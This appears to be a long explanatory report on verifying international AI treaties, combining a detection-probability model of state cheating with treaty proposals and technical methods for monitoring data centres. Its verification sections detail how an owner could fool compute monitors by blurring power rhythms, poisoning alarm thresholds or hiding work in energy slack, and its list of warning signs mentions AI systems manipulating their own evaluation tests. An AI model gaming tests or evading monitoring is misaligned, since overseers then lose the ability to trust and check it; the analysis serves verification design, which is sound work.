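A government that has signed an AI treaty can keep it or cheat and hope that the other parties find out too late. Its choice depends on how much it values each outcome and how likely the others are to catch it. A simple inequality relates these quantities and shows how fear of the technology can reduce the need for inspections and penalties.

### The condition for compliance

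Let C be the value to a state of keeping the agreement while its rival keeps it too. Let W be the value of cheating and succeeding. Let D be the value of cheating when the other parties discover it in time, meaning early enough to respond before the cheater gains from it. If p is the chance of timely detection, a cheater expects pD + (1 − p)W. Cheating does not pay when C is at least that much, which is the case when

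p ≥ (W − C)/(W − D).

The right-hand side is the critical detection probability. It rises with the temptation to cheat, W − C, and falls as the penalty for failure grows. Unlike in the earlier payoff tables, the government here knows that its rival is holding back and decides whether to exploit that.

Suppose W is 100, C is 40 and D is −20. The critical probability is then 60/120, or 0.5, so inspectors need at least an even chance of catching a cheat in time. If the other parties can threaten much worse consequences, lowering D to −140, the critical probability drops to 60/240, or 0.25.

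Suppose a successful cheat also carries a 10% chance that the state loses control of its own system, an outcome it values at −200. W falls to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−200) = 70. With D back at −20, the critical probability is 30/90, or one third. If the chance of losing control is 20%, W falls to 40, the same as C, so the state has no reason to cheat even if nobody is watching.

| Situation | W | C | D | Critical detection probability |
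|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 40 | −20 | 50% |
| Heavier penalty | 100 | 40 | −140 | 25% |
| Benefits for members | 100 | 60 | −20 | 33% |
| 10% chance of losing control | 70 | 40 | −20 | 33% |
| 20% chance of losing control | 40 | 40 | −20 | 0% |

Enforcement and belief in the danger can therefore partly replace each other. In this example, believing there is a 10% chance of losing control deters a government as much as adding 60 points to the penalty would. A safety body without powers could help hold a treaty together if it convinced a government of that risk. But it would have to convince the government that might cheat, because one government's fear doesn't deter a confident rival.

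Each of the other tools changes a different term in the inequality. Inspectors raise p. Export controls can lower W by leaving a cheater with too few chips to make much progress. Penalties lower D, and benefits that only members receive raise C.

### Surviving the other side's cheating

All of these values are guesses. No government publishes what winning an AI race would be worth to it, so its rival has to estimate the figure. If the rival values successful cheating at 150 instead of 100, the critical probability is 65%. Inspectors with a 50% chance of catching the rival would not deter it, and its cheating would succeed half the time.

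Each side must therefore ask whether it could survive the other's cheating, as well as whether it would cheat itself. Suppose that racing from the start is worth 10 to the home government, while losing to a rival that cheated is worth −100. If there is a 50% chance of detecting cheating in time to resume the race, a cheating rival leaves the home government with −45 on average. Joining the treaty is then better than racing only if the government thinks its rival is less than about 35% likely to cheat. If it fears annihilation and counts losing as −1,000, the limit falls to about 6%. Better detection makes cheating both less likely and less harmful.

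*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same condition to a joint pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. For each country, a successful breakout is worth 3.2, compliance 2.5 and a return to racing 1. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter a breakout, but a country that tried one anyway would succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that success rate to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which in this example would cost more than either country gains from the pause.

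Inspectors may also be less likely to catch a cheat than their best instruments suggest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a paper on how to check limits on large AI systems, points out that a cheater will choose the route where inspectors are least likely to look. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations in declared data centres but only 30% of hidden projects, the chance of catching a cheat, p, is about 30%.

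### The time to respond

Timely detection gets harder the longer a pause lasts. In Gan's model, both countries stop improving their AI, but their stocks of chips keep growing, with compute doubling every six months. A follower that broke the pause at the start would need 12 months to catch the paused leader, which is longer than its six-month lag because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes. After a year of pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Inspectors who took ten months to find a secret project would be in time at the start of the pause but not a year later.

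In the main example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. That limit falls to 11 months if the leader needs two months to restart its own programme. It rises to about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, but if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is never worth it. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These figures depend on values Gan chose for illustration, so they are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The more reliable result is that the response time shrinks as long as chips keep accumulating.

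Checking more often is one remedy. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much they raise the first defector's chance of winning. If devices in the chips reported violations almost immediately, a defector might have only hours to do something decisive.

If racing looks too deadly, a government that catches its rival breaking the treaty may prefer to stay paused rather than carry out its threat to resume the race, and the rival can count on that. When Gan sets the chance that a race ends in catastrophe at 80%, the leader's threat to restart is not credible for the first six months, and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. The threat becomes credible later because safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly. A government's fear of AI thus lowers its W, but can also weaken its threats against a government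 without that fear. A penalty that didn't require anyone to build dangerous AI would avoid this problem.

### Do treaties need penalties?

Scholars of international law disagree about how much penalties matter. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes, a former US State Department lawyer, and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments usually keep their treaties because they negotiate terms that suit them, and because deciding afresh whether to obey each rule would take a lot of effort. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skill to carry out a promise, or the time needed to make changes. They recommended clarifying the rules, settling disputes early and helping governments that struggle to comply, because sanctions are expensive and governments rarely use them.

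George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that governments comply so well because most treaties require little more than governments would have done anyway. A deep commitment, one that requires a large change in behaviour, creates a larger temptation to cheat and needs a larger penalty. Governments' good record under shallow treaties is therefore poor evidence that they would comply with deep ones.

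The inequality supports Downs and his colleagues on this point. If an AI treaty only obliged governments to report serious accidents, C might be 95, with W still at 100 and D at −20. The critical probability would then be 5/120, or about 4%. For a halt to frontier training, with C at 40, it would be 50%. Governments could therefore report accidents faithfully for ten years without showing that they would keep to a halt.

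But penalties do little to prevent a breach that nobody planned, and unclear rules can make them counterproductive. Suppose a state that keeps the treaty still has a 10% chance of being wrongly found guilty. With the heavy penalty of −140, the value of compliance falls from 40 to 22, and the critical probability rises from 25% to almost 33%. Heavier penalties therefore increase the need for clear terms and a fair way to resolve mistakes.

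Past treaties support both views. The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons deliberately, not because it misunderstood the treaty or lacked the money to comply. The ozone treaty combined trade bans with money and extra time for poorer countries. A limit on frontier AI would demand about as much of governments as a treaty can, so penalties look essential. Help and clarification would matter more for reporting rules and for countries with few experts.

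### A ban on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. Any country could join, but the United States and China would be in charge.

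The draft limits the total computation in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires advance approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need no approval. For existing models, it bans further training above 10²³ FLOP. Leading companies already exceed the main limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as much computation as that limit allows, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times as much by Belfield's figure.

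To make these limits enforceable, members would have to put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a declared, monitored facility. A cluster of about that size cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Sixteen H100s would need about two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and longer in practice, so anyone who wanted to cheat sooner would need more chips.

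Better algorithms would soon make a fixed limit too loose. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run could do after three years what once took 27 times as much computation. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training across unmonitored sites. It does not restrict research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis. The research restrictions are the most intrusive part of the proposal. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think it necessary here.

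#### Who decides

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the technical body that would run the monitoring. In an emergency, the technical body's director could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This emergency power would partly meet an AI treaty's need for fast revision.

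The vetoes restrain training in one part of the draft but can obstruct enforcement in another. A training run between the two limits needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either country can stop it. But a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site, needs the Council's consensus. The draft would therefore let the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. The Soviet Union had a similar power over investigations of its biological weapons. Each government would still have its own intelligence services and its inspectors at declared sites, but either could keep inspectors out of undeclared sites on its territory, where a hidden project would be.

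MIRI's other version of the treaty avoids this problem. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It proposes a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries, that can order a challenge inspection by majority vote. Neither the United States nor China could veto an inspection, but each would have to accept that other countries could outvote it, which the Soviet Union refused to do in 1946.

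The two-member draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer visits than periods to check, and an inspected party who can count the visits. If the inspector can commit to a random pattern of visits, the other side complies while visits remain. A country that received its twentieth visit in October might therefore comply until then and cheat until January. The Council could keep a few extra inspections in reserve, but only if both members agreed.

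#### Joining and leaving

Governments would not have to accept all this at once. Scher and colleagues describe six possible stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and both countries begin research on verification.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, and announce large training runs in advance.
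3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on the problems that make superintelligence unsafe.
6. Governments allow its development under continued supervision.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September resembles part of the second stage, although the two governments have not made the promises in the first. Starting with easy steps is sensible because they need little enforcement and build experience. But Downs and his colleagues would warn that success in the early stages would be weak evidence of whether either country would stop training frontier models.

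A member could leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. It would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. After it left, the remaining members could still take action, up to military force, against any attempt to build superintelligence. North Korea, by contrast, kept its reactor and plutonium when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

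A state that had decided to race would be unlikely to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, and they suggest stronger options: the United States and China could each install switches to permanently shut down the other's clusters, or place important data centres in third countries. Either arrangement would make leaving much less attractive. But it would also let a rival government or hackers cripple either country's economy in a crisis, so military planners on both sides would probably object.

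### An atomic agency for AI

Belfield proposes a less restrictive system modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would let companies keep building frontier models, provided their governments supervised them properly. National regulators would require notice and a risk assessment before the largest training runs, and might eventually require companies to get approval. They would also check security, audit data centres, and test models before release. An International AI Agency would monitor whether each country's regulation met a common standard. Like the atomic agency, it would also help members share in the technology's benefits.

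A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to take part. Only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced AI chips. In the inequality, this makes membership more valuable and leaves a country caught cheating worse off. It also does much to discourage withdrawal, because a country that left would lose its certification and its supply of new chips. It would keep its existing chips, so the penalty would grow only as they became outdated.

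At the International Atomic Energy Agency, a board of 35 countries judges whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement and can refer it to the UN Security Council. The United States and China are among the five permanent members that can veto action there. An AI agency with the same procedure could expose a violation by either country but could not count on the Security Council to penalise it.

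An AI treaty that copied the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty too closely would have a larger gap. The nuclear treaty lets the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian plants to open to inspectors. The same exemption for the leading AI powers would leave out the United States and China, the two countries most likely to race. The chip agreement would also give little leverage over the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and its leverage over China would shrink as Chinese factories improved.

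Belfield expected the system to grow from steps that governments had taken by 2024, but governments have since reversed some of them. President Trump revoked the American order on reporting large training runs in January 2025, and the network of safety institutes has dropped "safety" from its name. The system is still a plausible way to supervise many countries with small AI industries. It is much less convincing as a way to restrain the leading countries unless they accept the same inspections as everyone else.

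### Warning signs and automatic brakes

A narrower pact would let development continue until something went wrong. Shlomit Wagman, who used to lead Israel's authority against money laundering, argues that rivals who will never agree on values or on the right speed for AI could still agree in advance on when to brake. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests several warning signs:

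- AI systems rapidly take over AI research.
- They become better at manipulating the tests that evaluate them.
- They come much closer to dangerous biological or cyber abilities.
- A developer's use of compute rises unusually fast.
- People lose sight of what increasingly autonomous systems are doing.

If the signs showed that dangerous abilities were approaching faster than safeguards, specified development steps would slow or stop. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. He wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance makes strategic sense, which is what the inequality requires.

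Such a pact would be easy to join, because governments would give up nothing on the first day. They might also accept a brake more readily before they know which of them it will affect most. But the brake would come into force just when powerful AI seemed close and W was at its highest. After years of requiring little, the treaty would suddenly require major concessions.

Most of the signs are also inside companies. A foreign government might notice a surge in compute, but not a model that had learned to cheat on a test. A developer would have a reason to skip a test if it expected that a bad result would stop its work. The pact would need independent evaluators whom both countries trusted and who were required to test on a fixed schedule.

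Someone must also decide when a sign has appeared. If Washington and Beijing both had to agree, the pause would not be automatic, since either could deny the evidence. It would be more reliable to let a panel of experts or a fixed measurement trigger a short pause that the governments could end only together. Without a notice period for leaving the treaty, a country could quit on the day the pause began, so the notice period should be longer than the first pause.

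The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a scenario called Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. Under the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. According to Gan's summary, both countries declare their compute, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited clusters. The plan aims to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, told Semafor that gaining the benefits of AI growth requires avoiding its risks.

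A five-year pause is far longer than the 19-month limit in Gan's main example, so Plan A would need cheaper monitoring or faster responses than that example assumes. Gan finds that a verified promise to do equal safety research would extend the limit to about 25 months by making cooperation more valuable. Slower growth in the number of chips would also help. The MIRI draft would allow its Council to cap chip production for this reason, and Plan A could include the same rule.

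### Countries outside the agreement

An agreement between the United States and China could still fail because of a third country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. Any long halt therefore has to include countries that are not yet near the frontier.

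The MIRI draft would encourage other countries to join mainly by controlling access to chips. Only members could buy AI chips, and they would have to use them under supervision. Non-members could also lose access to rented chips and AI services if necessary. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion in June 2026 that members could deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. These measures would be powerful against a country with no chip industry.

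Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but probably could not sign an AI treaty as a state. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but it accepts International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest the same approach for AI.

Less powerful countries would have good reason to resent a treaty run by Washington and Beijing, which would control their access to a valuable technology without giving them a vote. India already objects to rules that would make the present gap permanent. The 15-member council would address this complaint better, but the larger powers might reject it. Offering outsiders cheap access to existing AI services would be a useful compromise because it would make membership more valuable without giving anyone a veto.

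### Keeping a treaty at home

Even a government that intends to keep a treaty may fail to enforce it at home. China's AI regulators have little independence from the Communist Party, and local officials gain from investment and prestigious companies in their area. During the air pollution campaign that began in 2013, some local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Officials who prize a local AI laboratory could likewise delay inspections or overlook chips bought on the grey market. A laboratory might also divide a project into models just below the treaty's limit and combine them later.

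A treaty with China is still possible. International inspectors already work with Chinese regulators at civilian nuclear sites, and Beijing can impose its will quickly on issues it cares about. A treaty could require central inspection teams and pay for training and equipment, as Chayes and Chayes would recommend. Penalties would still give Beijing a reason to discipline its provinces.

The United States has different difficulties. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999. A president could make a less formal agreement, but a successor could abandon it. Congress can also weaken inspections after the country joins. For example, the 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. A similar clause for data centres would let the president refuse inspections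 of the sites China most wanted to see.

Restrictions on research would also face a constitutional challenge. Since 1946, American law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. Courts have never settled whether this "born secret" rule violates freedom of speech. In 1979, the government dropped its best-known case, against a magazine that planned to describe the hydrogen bomb. Scher and colleagues also point to existing controls on sharing sensitive technology with foreigners and on publishing some inventions. These would help, but a ban on publishing better training methods would affect far more ordinary science.

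The MIRI draft would supplement national regulators with American and Chinese inspectors at approved training runs, and would let both countries interview researchers. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that about 5,000 technical staff work at the leading AI companies, so following many of them is feasible. Members would also have to offer asylum to people who reported violations. These measures would make a coordinated deception harder, but would require each country to let a rival question its best engineers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification methods, leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and warns that legal and sovereignty problems may become limiting before technical ones do.

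### The case against a treaty

In their Lawfare essay, McBride and Thierer doubt that rivals would keep their promises or give inspectors enough access. They also argue that people disagree even within one country about what a "safe" or "aligned" AI is, so governments with different political systems can hardly write a shared definition into law. They add that limits on AI systems could restrict speech, which the American constitution protects. They prefer that the United States keep its lead and limit itself to dialogue.

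Two governments can measure training computation without agreeing on censorship or human rights, so the objection about definitions has little force against a limit on computation. Wagman's pact also requires them to agree only on catastrophes that neither wants. The speech objection applies mainly to research bans and limits on what models may say, so a treaty that only capped training runs would mostly avoid it. However, the cap would become less effective as algorithms improved.

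Giving inspectors access is a harder problem. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (November 2026), Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on how companies develop frontier AI. The MIRI draft would require companies to show inspectors all the code and data for medium-sized training runs, which is far more than a count of chips. Companies and armed forces would oppose that requirement.

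McBride and Thierer also warn that other countries would use American restraint to catch up. In Gan's model, a pause that both sides keep leaves the gap in capability unchanged, but Scher and colleagues concede that their much longer halt would give up the American lead. A government that values the lead for its own sake would see this as a large loss. Miotti replies that no country has an interest in superintelligence that nobody can control, even if that country built it. That is true if the danger is as great as he believes, and a government that shared his view of the danger would have little reason to cheat. Convincing Washington and Beijing of the danger would make every part of a treaty easier to enforce.

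The argument that states cheat when their security is at stake gives a government that remains unconvinced good reason to reject an unverified promise, but it does not show that a verified one must fail. In the starting example, a state that believes cheating would bring a huge advantage still complies if the others have a 50% chance of catching it in time and a response it fears. Inspectors would need to have that chance of catching a government even when it was trying to deceive them.

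## Monitoring known chips and data centres

Suppose a treaty lets companies run existing AI models for their customers but limits the training of new ones. A member declares a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, and the owner says they are used only for inference, which means answering users' questions. Inspectors could not confirm this by walking through the building. They would see the same racks, cables and cooling pipes if the chips were training a forbidden model, because both jobs use the same kind of arithmetic and a chip can switch between them in seconds.

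The owner could cheat with a small fraction of the chips. MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At full speed, all 100,000 chips would pass that limit in under three hours, and 1% of them would pass it in about twelve days. Inspectors therefore have to account for almost everything the chips do to raise p, the chance of timely detection. The owner could move some chips elsewhere, run a second job beside the declared one, or lie about the declared job, and inspectors need different methods to catch each.

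### Counting the chips

Inspectors first need a reliable list of chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect tracking chips to work better than searching for secret data centres, because so few companies make chips. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a scheme in which inspectors follow every new chip from the factory through testing and packaging until the buyer installs it in a monitored building. Buyers of older chips would have to declare them, and inspectors would check the declarations.

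Inspectors can do most of this checking with a random sample. If 1,000 of the 100,000 registered chips had left the building, inspectors who looked for 300 of them at random would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing. But the owner could put copied serial numbers on dummy chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to govern AI through its hardware, mentions identifiers based on tiny physical differences between chips, though these still need research. Inspectors could also measure how quickly a chip answers a signal to help verify where it is, a method that matters most for export controls.

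Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start visiting declared sites immediately. They would count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses tamper-evident cameras, and it checks the designs of nuclear plants during construction for hidden rooms and pipes. Seven of the eight treaty proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares would send inspectors to declared sites. But visits take a lot of labour, and a camera pointed at a rack doesn't show what the chips are calculating.

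Inspectors could also make some forbidden work impractical by limiting the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups, for example of 128, with fast links inside each group and a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text answers to customers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. This needs only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. But developers are learning to train with less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) across continents over ordinary internet connections, and that one project exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. The limit would slow a cheat down, but the parties would have to keep tightening it.

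### The rhythm of training

When thousands of chips train a model together, they draw high power while calculating and less while exchanging results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data to test whether a meter on a data centre's main supply could detect this cycle. When the owner did not try to hide the cycle, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

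They then tried eight ways to disguise training. Only one worked, which was to vary the amount of work in each step so widely that the rhythm blurred. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but monitoring over a whole day still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to produce an equally good model. The meter would therefore reduce W, the value of successful cheating, as well as raise p.

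The method still needs to be tested in a real data centre. It detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so a harmless job with a similar cycle could trigger it, and training without such a cycle might go undetected.

Sensors on individual chips give more detail. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a probe on the power cable of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. Software analysing the probe's readings distinguished training from inference and from work unrelated to AI with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to the software. The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of them, an improved detector caught at least 99% of the disguised training.

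A detector that learns from examples of cheating may miss new kinds of cheating. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided this with a detector that learns only what the declared work looks like and flags anything else. Over a day of recordings from one H200, the detector caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson inserted between stretches of inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

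Kimpson also found that an owner who trains a model while inspectors are recording the declared work can cause the software to treat training as normal. Adding 18 five-second snippets of training to the 340 snippets used to set the alarm threshold reduced detection of one hidden run to zero. The software still detected training that ran alone on the chip, so a simple test of the alarm would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors would need complete control of the chip while recording.

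False alarms would also multiply in a large data centre. At the rate Kimpson measured, 100,000 chips, each with a probe, would produce about 11,000 an hour. Since a large training run needs many chips, inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when hundreds of chips triggered them together. An owner might then spread the forbidden work thinly to keep the number of simultaneous alarms below that threshold.

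### How much work could stay hidden

Power readings can also help inspectors estimate the total computation and compare it with what the owner declared. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much extra work an owner could hide even if inspectors measured power perfectly. Hiding work is possible because the energy used per operation varies. On Nvidia's older A100 chip, it differed by a factor of 13.5 between number formats, and by a factor of almost 2 depending on the numbers the chip multiplied. An owner can do the declared work in the way that uses the least energy, let inspectors assume that it used more, and use the difference for undeclared work.

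Let h be the share of a chip's capacity that the declared work uses. By their measurements, the energy that inspectors cannot account for could power hidden work of up to 2.14h + 0.26 times the chip's capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the chip's free time, which limits it to 2(1 − h) times capacity. The factor of 2 is there because hidden work could use a less precise number format that runs twice as fast. More declared work therefore raises the energy limit but lowers the time limit. The two limits are equal when h is about 0.42, where the owner could hide up to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared format.

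That is an upper limit. The researchers also designed a schedule to match the expected energy use, and it hid at least 0.41 of capacity. Either figure is far too high for a treaty. With further checks, including re-running the declared work under the same conditions, the upper limit falls to 0.059, about 6% of capacity.

Whether 6% is small enough depends on the treaty's compute limit. If the figure held for the data centre with 100,000 H100s, the hidden share could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about two days. It would need more than six months to reach 10²⁶, the level at which a former US rule required companies to report training runs. This kind of monitoring therefore suits a limit near the frontier much better than the very low one MIRI wants.

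The formula also shows that a fully occupied chip has no capacity left for hidden work. A treaty could require owners to switch off chips they don't need, which inspectors can confirm with a power meter much more easily than they can use one to identify a computation. But an owner might keep the chips busy with forbidden work and invent a legitimate job to explain it, so inspectors also have to check that the declared work is real.

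### Repeating a sample of the work

To stop an owner from rewriting the records later, inspectors could keep a hash of every message that enters or leaves the site. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would compute these hashes. Inspectors would keep only the hashes, which do not reveal the messages. Later they would choose some at random and require the owner to produce the matching data for a check in a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 such checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however large the data centre was.

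The device would also rewrite unused fields in the messages and even out their timing, because an owner could hide information in both. The owner could still train a forbidden model inside the building but would have trouble getting it out. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Inspectors would then repeat some of the recorded work on their own computers and check whether the results matched. For years this looked unreliable because chips round off after each addition, so adding a long list of numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Results often differed slightly even when nobody had cheated, so an owner could blame rounding for small differences actually caused by altered software or a hidden message.

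*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that these differences are mostly predictable from the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests the chip handled together. When Cankaya fixed these conditions, repeated runs agreed to the last bit, except with some software that adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. An emulator running on ordinary processors could predict the exact results of four types of Nvidia chip, so inspectors would not need to own the same hardware. The owner would have to record one extra number at each step, the number of requests in the batch. Any mismatch would then be evidence of a false declaration.

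Cankaya's result covers inference. For training, inspectors could rerun randomly chosen segments and check that each leads from one saved version of the model to the next. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, warns that an owner might fabricate a plausible record of training that never took place, so inspectors would need further tests to catch forgeries.

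### Signed reports from the chips

The most direct evidence would come from the chips. A chip can hold a secret digital key and use it to sign a report that it produced a certain model from certain code and data. If the reports account for the site's full capacity, and none of the work contributed to a forbidden run, the owner has shown that no such run took place there. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls this compute accounting and proposes a secure processor beside the AI chip that could issue the reports and confirm when the chip was idle.

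Current chips are not secure enough for this kind of monitoring. Nvidia's H100 counts its own operations, but Ansari notes that the counters are meant for debugging and that an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that 55 vulnerabilities came to light in Intel's and AMD's secure computing technology in 2024 alone. The owner also has physical possession of the chips, and the supplier may be a company in a rival country.

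Signed reports also depend on sound cryptography. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. They said the weaknesses did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Replacing cryptography built into a chip requires a new chip, according to Ansari, so it would be wise to choose the newer standards from the start.

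### Six layers

Every method so far can be evaded, so Baker and colleagues recommend six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own.

| Layer | What inspectors learn from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which code, data and models the chips used | Hackers or an untrusted supplier could defeat them |
| Network taps | What data the machines exchanged | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
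| Physical sensors, with re-running of work | Whether the declared work explains all the computation | Estimates leave a margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | What employees choose to report | A violator may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Whether employees' accounts agree | Employees may lie well |
| National intelligence | What spies and intercepted messages reveal | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

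The layers can reinforce each other. A state that wanted to falsify its chips' reports would need engineers to find a flaw or change the design, and any of them might tell an inspector. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. This protection may weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering.

If each of the six layers has only a 30% chance of catching a violation in time, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. The combined chance of detection is therefore about 88%, well above the 50% needed to deter cheating in the previous section's starting example.

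Independence here means that a failure in one layer doesn't make a failure in another more likely. That is doubtful, because the same hacked computer might analyse data from both the network taps and the power sensors, and a developer might evade both whistleblower programmes and interviews by using a small, closely watched team. If the three technical layers always failed together, and so did the three that rely on people, the combined chance of detection would be 1 − 0.7², or 51%. If all six always failed together, it would be 30%. The parties should therefore give the layers separate suppliers, staff and computers, even if sharing would be cheaper.

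Adding monitoring layers also increases the number of false alarms. If each of six independent layers wrongly indicated a violation in 1% of months, there would be at least one false alarm in about half of all years. An alarm from one layer should therefore lead to a closer inspection, and penalties should wait until another layer confirms the violation.

### What inspectors could use now

Ansari rates how ready the 20 hardware methods are. Some fall into more than one group because a method that works with a cooperative owner may fail against a hostile state.

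| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | On-site inspections, cloud companies' billing records, rough monitoring of power use |
| Near-term engineering | A chip registry, identity checks on cloud customers, software that estimates a chip's location |
| Needs research | Secure operation counters in chips, proof that a training run happened as declared, signed reports that a hostile state can't forge |
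| Speculative | Large training runs that start only after several governments have entered their keys |

The methods a treaty between rivals needs most are mainly in the third group. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop monitoring features for chips, plus four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. In total, Ansari expects the most important methods to take six to eight years or more. By then they may be harder to introduce. Governments can insist on new features because chipmaking is concentrated in a few companies, but Ansari thinks this concentration could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. These ratings and dates are one researcher's reading of the published work, not a survey of experts.

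Some of the research is moving faster than that. In April 2026, Ansari could find no published study of how often power monitoring wrongly detects training. By late November, Kimpson and colleagues had published false alarm rates for simulated data centres, and Kimpson had published one for a real chip. Inspectors could also attach power sensors to existing equipment. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use.

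*Beyond Training* (2026), a similar survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, is more optimistic. It finds that 15 of 20 methods already have a commercial product, although these products meet governments' needs unevenly and cryptographic proof is again among the least ready. It also notes that developers can partly replace computation during training with computation during use. A treaty that checked only for training would therefore miss some of the ways a racing state could make its AI more powerful.

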